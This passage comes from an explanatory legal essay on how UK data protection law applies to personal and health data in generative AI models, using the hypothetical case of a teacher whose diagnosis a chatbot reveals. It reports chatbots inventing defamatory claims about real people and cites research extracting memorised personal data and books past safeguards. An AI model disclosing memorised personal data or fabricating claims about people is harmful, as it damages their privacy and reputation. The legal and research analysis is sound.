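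The ICO took its own position in October 2026 on "whether foundation models themselves may contain personal data", as DIGIT puts it. Stan describes it similarly, but the coverage doesn't say what the ICO concluded. Unless the ICO has reversed itself, it doesn't share Hamburg's view. In its December 2024 response, it told developers who had argued that their models don't store personal data that its guidance had said since 2020 that AI models can contain such data. It added that generative models may embed training data in a retrievable form, and it wanted more research into when this happens.

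The law firm A&O Shearman says the ICO refused to equate output filters with deleting data from a model, a distinction that would be pointless if models never held data. It is still unclear how likely extraction must be before the ICO treats a model as personal data, and developers can't assume that the EDPB's threshold applies in the UK.

A UK tribunal might start from what the developer itself can do, as the Court of Appeal did in the DSG case. That would make anonymity harder to claim. A developer that has kept the pages it crawled can compare the model's outputs with them and confirm which statements about people came from those pages, something an outsider usually can't do.

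### Repeating, inferring and inventing a diagnosis

A recruiter asks a chatbot about Hannah Reeve's health, and it answers that she has multiple sclerosis. The model may have reproduced this from her blog post, inferred it from other facts or made it up.

| Source of the answer | Do the parameters hold health data about Reeve? | Is the answer health data about her? |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised text | Yes on the EDPB's test, if extraction is likely enough; no on Hamburg's view | Yes |
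| Inference from other facts, such as a post about her infusions that the recruiter pasted in | No, only general associations between treatments and illnesses | Yes, once it links her to an illness |
| Invention | No | Yes, even though it is false |

The second row involves the ICO's intention test for inferences. The post about infusions may be ambiguous, but the recruiter plainly intends to infer something about Reeve's health and is therefore processing special category data, however uncertain the result. The company that runs the chatbot could say it did not intend to infer anything about Reeve. That defence is weaker once the chatbot has produced a sentence naming her and her illness, because the sentence states the fact outright.

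False statements about a person also count as personal data, since the right to correction covers data that is inaccurate. In March 2025 the campaign group noyb complained to Norway's regulator after ChatGPT described a man named Arve Hjalmar Holmen as the convicted murderer of two of his sons. He had never been accused of any crime, but the answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. Mixing in accurate details is worse than inventing everything, because it makes the false claims believable.

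The company running the chatbot is normally a controller for its answers. Someone who questions the chatbot at home out of curiosity falls outside the UK GDPR, which exempts purely personal activity, but a recruiter who questions it as part of their job is also a controller. The ICO's *Generative AI fifth call for evidence* bases these roles on which organisation actually controls why and how personal data is used, so contracts don't settle them.

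Some developers argued that they only process data on behalf of the businesses that build on their models. The law firm Osborne Clarke's update *Artificial intelligence* says the ICO thinks this is unlikely, because the developer's training decisions so strongly influence what happens later. SCL's *ICO responds to consultation series on generative AI* (2024) reports that the regulator kept its position on controllership after consultation. If the recruiter had used a product built on another company's model, Reeve could therefore have a claim against the model's developer as well as the firm that sold the product.

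If the recruiter runs a downloaded model, the developer can't block the answer. *Harnessing Innovation and Growth Opportunities from AI Foundation Models*, a paper by the DRCF (a forum of UK regulators that includes the ICO), tells developers to consider this loss of control before they release a model trained on personal data.

### How often models do each of these

Researchers have shown that language models memorise some of their training text. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2023), Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues estimated that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, had memorised at least 1% of its training data. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages of training data from the model behind ChatGPT for about $200. Of the outputs they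 checked for personal information, 16.9% contained memorised details such as names, phone numbers and email addresses.

Later models can retain far longer passages. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book almost word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3, but only 4% from GPT-4.1. They used different settings for each model, so the figures aren't a fair comparison of the four companies, but they show that the safeguards on widely used chatbots didn't reliably stop them from reproducing memorised text.

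Copies and quotations of Harry Potter appear all over the web, while Reeve's post may appear only once, so the book is a poor guide to her case. *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?* (Lehman, Jain and colleagues, 2021) is a closer test. The researchers inserted invented patient names into hospital notes and trained a language model on them. Simple methods couldn't meaningfully recover which patient had which condition. The model was tiny by current standards and the researchers warned that stronger attacks might succeed, so this is weak reassurance about a 2026 model. The chance of extraction is probably low for an ordinary person whose illness appears on one page, but it is much higher for somebody whose diagnosis was in the news or whose post many other sites copied.

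There is strong evidence that models can infer ordinary facts about people, but little evidence that they can infer facts about health. Staab and colleagues tested nine models on 520 Reddit profiles. GPT-4 did best, guessing users' details with up to 85% accuracy, and the right answer was among its top three guesses about 95% of the time. The eight attributes tested included age, income and place of birth, but none of the nine special categories. These accuracy rates don't apply to illnesses, most of which are rare.

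Suppose one person in 450 has multiple sclerosis, and a model identifies 90% of people with the disease from their writing but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among 45,000 people, it flags 90 of the 100 who have the disease and 449 who don't. Only about one flagged person in six has the disease, yet all 539 inferences are health data about someone. If an employer believes a wrong inference, the person it describes may suffer as much as Reeve does.

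In April 2025, OpenAI published test results showing how often its models make up answers to factual questions about public figures. Its o3 model gave false answers 33% of the time and the smaller o4-mini 48%. Newer models may do much better, particularly when they search the web. The results don't show how often a chatbot would invent an illness for a teacher who isn't famous, and a cautious model would decline to answer.

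### What Reeve can ask for

Reeve hears about the recruiter's question from a friend. A useful first step is to find out whether the chatbot searched the web while answering. If it found her blog that way, the diagnosis may not be in the model, and she could fix the problem by taking the post down. If the chatbot gives the same answer without a search, the model is more likely to be the source.

She starts by asking for a copy of her data under Article 15, which also entitles her to know where the data came from and why it is being used. The developer has one month to reply, or up to three if the request is complex, and the 2025 Act confirms that it only has to make a reasonable and proportionate search. It can easily search stored text for "Hannah Reeve". But the search will match other women with her name, and it will miss her post if the cleaning software removed the banner containing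 her name. A developer may then say that it can't identify her in the data. Slaughter and May note that the ICO addressed this argument in 2024. Under Article 11 the developer has to show that it can't identify her, and Reeve can overcome the difficulty by providing more information, such as her blog's web address.

Nobody can look up a person in a model's parameters. The developer can ask the model about Reeve and send her the answers, but even if none mentions her illness, a differently worded question might lead to an answer that does. If the developer deleted its crawl after training, she may never learn whether her post was in it. Deleting the crawl protects her from a breach of that data but also removes the best evidence for any complaint.

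Next she objects under Article 21, which applies because the developer relies on legitimate interests. She has to give reasons related to her situation, such as that her pupils' parents might read the answer. The developer must then stop using her data unless it has compelling grounds that outweigh her interests. It would struggle to find any for a single post, because a model trained on trillions of tokens will work just as well without it. Objecting before training can therefore protect her completely, provided the developer finds every copy. If she objects later, the developer can still leave the post out of its next dataset, but the current model has already been trained on it.

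Rectification under Article 16 does not help her while the answer is accurate. If the chatbot had wrongly said she has lupus, she could demand a correction and, under Article 18, ask the developer to restrict its use of the data while it checks. A correction is difficult to make when no file contains the error. In April 2024 noyb complained that ChatGPT kept getting a public figure's date of birth wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could not correct the date and could block it only by blocking everything else about the person too.

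Accurate data can also go out of date, such as when somebody recovers from an illness. In its draft on scraping, the EDPB recommends that developers record when they collected data and validate the data before training. That could help a developer exclude old pages, but the model may still present an illness from ten years ago as current.

Erasure under Article 17 matters most to Reeve. She can claim it if her objection succeeds or if the developer processed her data unlawfully. The developer could invoke the exception for freedom of expression and information, but the public has little need to know a teacher's diagnosis. Erasing the post from the stored crawl is straightforward. Whether she can also demand its removal from the model depends on whether the model contains it, a question on which Hamburg and the EDPB disagree.

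The ICO has acknowledged that nobody has resolved how to remove a person's details from a trained model, but the right to erasure still applies. The basic duty to erase in Article 17 makes no allowance for "available technology and the cost of implementation". That allowance covers only the duty of a controller that has published the data to tell other controllers about the request. This duty would apply to a developer that released its model's parameters.

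### What the developer can do, and how well it works

The developer can remove Reeve's post from its stored data and add the blog's address to its blocklist. This takes little effort and is reliable for that address, but it can miss copies on other sites. To catch those copies, the developer would have to keep some record of the post's content, which would itself be health data about her. It could reduce that problem by storing fingerprints of short passages instead of the text. Removal protects her only from later models, but the wait may be short because a new model comes out every few months.

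A developer that runs the chatbot itself can block outputs immediately. The simplest filter stops any answer that contains Hannah Reeve's name, but it also blocks answers about other people with the same name. In late 2024, users noticed a block of this kind when ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write "David Mayer". OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake. A narrower filter would block only answers that link a Hannah Reeve to an illness, but it might miss an answer that describes her without naming her, such as "the Leeds teacher who blogged about her scan".

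*Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2023) describes a filter that stopped every exact copy of training text, but the model still revealed the same information in slightly altered form. A filter can therefore reduce the chance that a recruiter learns about Reeve's illness, but it can't eliminate it.

Machine unlearning changes the model itself. The developer trains it a little further to make it less likely to produce the unwanted facts, while checking that its other abilities survive. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested this in *TOFU* by training models on facts about 200 invented authors and then trying to make them forget some of those authors. None of the standard methods they tried left a model behaving as if it had never trained on the authors it was meant to forget.

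*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that compressing a model, as people routinely do to run it on cheaper hardware, can also undo unlearning. With unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's usefulness, the model retained on average 21% of the targeted knowledge before compression and 83% after it. Much of the information had apparently been hidden rather than removed. Unlearning may still be worth trying as an extra layer, but a developer shouldn't tell Reeve that it has erased her data just because it has used unlearning.

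Retraining without the post is the only method certain to remove its influence. Meta reported using 30.8 million hours of processor time to train its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024. At an assumed $2 an hour, that is about $62 million, which no developer will spend on one request. A developer could instead collect requests and apply them all to its next model. This would add little cost per person, because the developer was going to train that model anyway. The new model could still infer or invent her diagnosis, and people who had downloaded the old model could keep using it.

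A sensible response to Reeve would therefore be to block the answer within days, delete the post from the stored data, exclude it from the next training run and tell her when the company will retire the present model. A&O Shearman report that the ICO was already concerned in 2024 that developers weren't enabling people to use their rights effectively, especially over scraped data. The stronger mechanisms that the ten companies have promised will help much more if they lead to this kind of response than if they only add a web form.

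### Whether unlawful training taints the model

Reeve published her own diagnosis, so the developer had an arguable Article 9 condition for her post, but it had none for Elaine's post about Martin. If a tribunal held that this made the training unlawful, the developer and every business using the model would want to know whether they could keep using it.

Hamburg's data protection commissioner thinks that the model contains no personal data, so a breach of data protection law during training doesn't affect whether using the model is lawful. On this view, a business that had no part in the scraping can rely on the model, though it remains responsible for the personal data in its own prompts and outputs. This gives businesses certainty, but it also means that a developer could break the law, pay a fine and keep the model that the breach made possible.

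For the EDPB, the effect of a breach in training depends on what the model retains and who uses it. If the model still contains personal data and the original developer runs it, regulators have to decide case by case how far the breach affects later processing. If another company deploys it, that company should have made an appropriate check on how the developer trained it, including whether a regulator or court had found a breach. If the model is anonymous, the breach shouldn't affect its later use. Developers therefore have a strong incentive to prove that their models are anonymous, and regulators have reason to examine that proof closely.

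UK law has not settled whether unlawful training makes later use of a model unlawful. The UK GDPR requires each act of processing to be lawful, which supports treating training and later use separately. But if the parameters hold Martin's diagnosis, the developer needs an Article 9 condition to keep storing it. The developer had no such condition during training and is unlikely to have gained one since. Storing the model would then be unlawful in itself, so it would hardly matter whether the unlawful training also tainted later use. A business that licensed the model through an interface would be better placed than one that downloaded it, because it would not store a copy of the parameters.

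### What a regulator or court could order

It would be uncontroversial for the ICO to issue an enforcement notice requiring the developer to delete the unlawful pages from its training set. An order to delete the model would be easier to defend if the model contained personal data. If it didn't, the developer would argue that deleting it remedies nothing, and the ICO would have to reply that the model itself is a product of the breach.

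Regulators elsewhere accept deletion as a possible remedy. The EDPB's Opinion 28/2024 lists fines, temporary limits on processing and erasure of part of a dataset, then erasure of the whole dataset or the model if narrower measures aren't enough. The US Federal Trade Commission has gone further in practice, requiring the photo storage company Everalbum in a 2021 settlement to delete the face recognition models it had developed with users' photographs.

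Everalbum was small, and few people depended on its models. It would be very hard to justify as proportionate the deletion of a foundation model used by hundreds of millions of people because of some of the pages it was trained on. The ICO could more plausibly order a developer to filter the model's outputs, stop distributing its parameters and retire it by a set date, with a successor trained on cleaned data. But an appeal normally suspends an enforcement notice, and developers often replace their models within a year, so the model could be obsolete before the tribunal ruled. An effective order would also have to cover later models trained on the old one's outputs, because those models can carry the same information.

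Martin can go to court without waiting for the ICO. He can seek an order that the developer comply with his rights, and compensation for damage, including distress. In *Farley v Paymaster* (2025), a case about pension statements posted to the wrong addresses, the Court of Appeal held that a data protection claim for compensation has no minimum threshold of seriousness, though a fear of misuse must be well founded. Martin would have a good claim if a colleague had read his diagnosis in a chatbot's answer. If he could show only that the post was in the training set, he would have to prove that this alone had caused him distress and that he had reasonable grounds for it.

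Millions of people whose sensitive data was unlawfully used to train a model can't easily claim together. In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), the Supreme Court blocked a claim on behalf of about four million iPhone users because it sought the same sum for everyone without proof of what each had suffered. The case arose under the older Data Protection Act 1998, but the obstacle is likely to remain under the current law. A developer that trained unlawfully on three million sensitive pages might therefore face only a handful of individual claims, and each claimant would first have to discover that their pages were in the training data.
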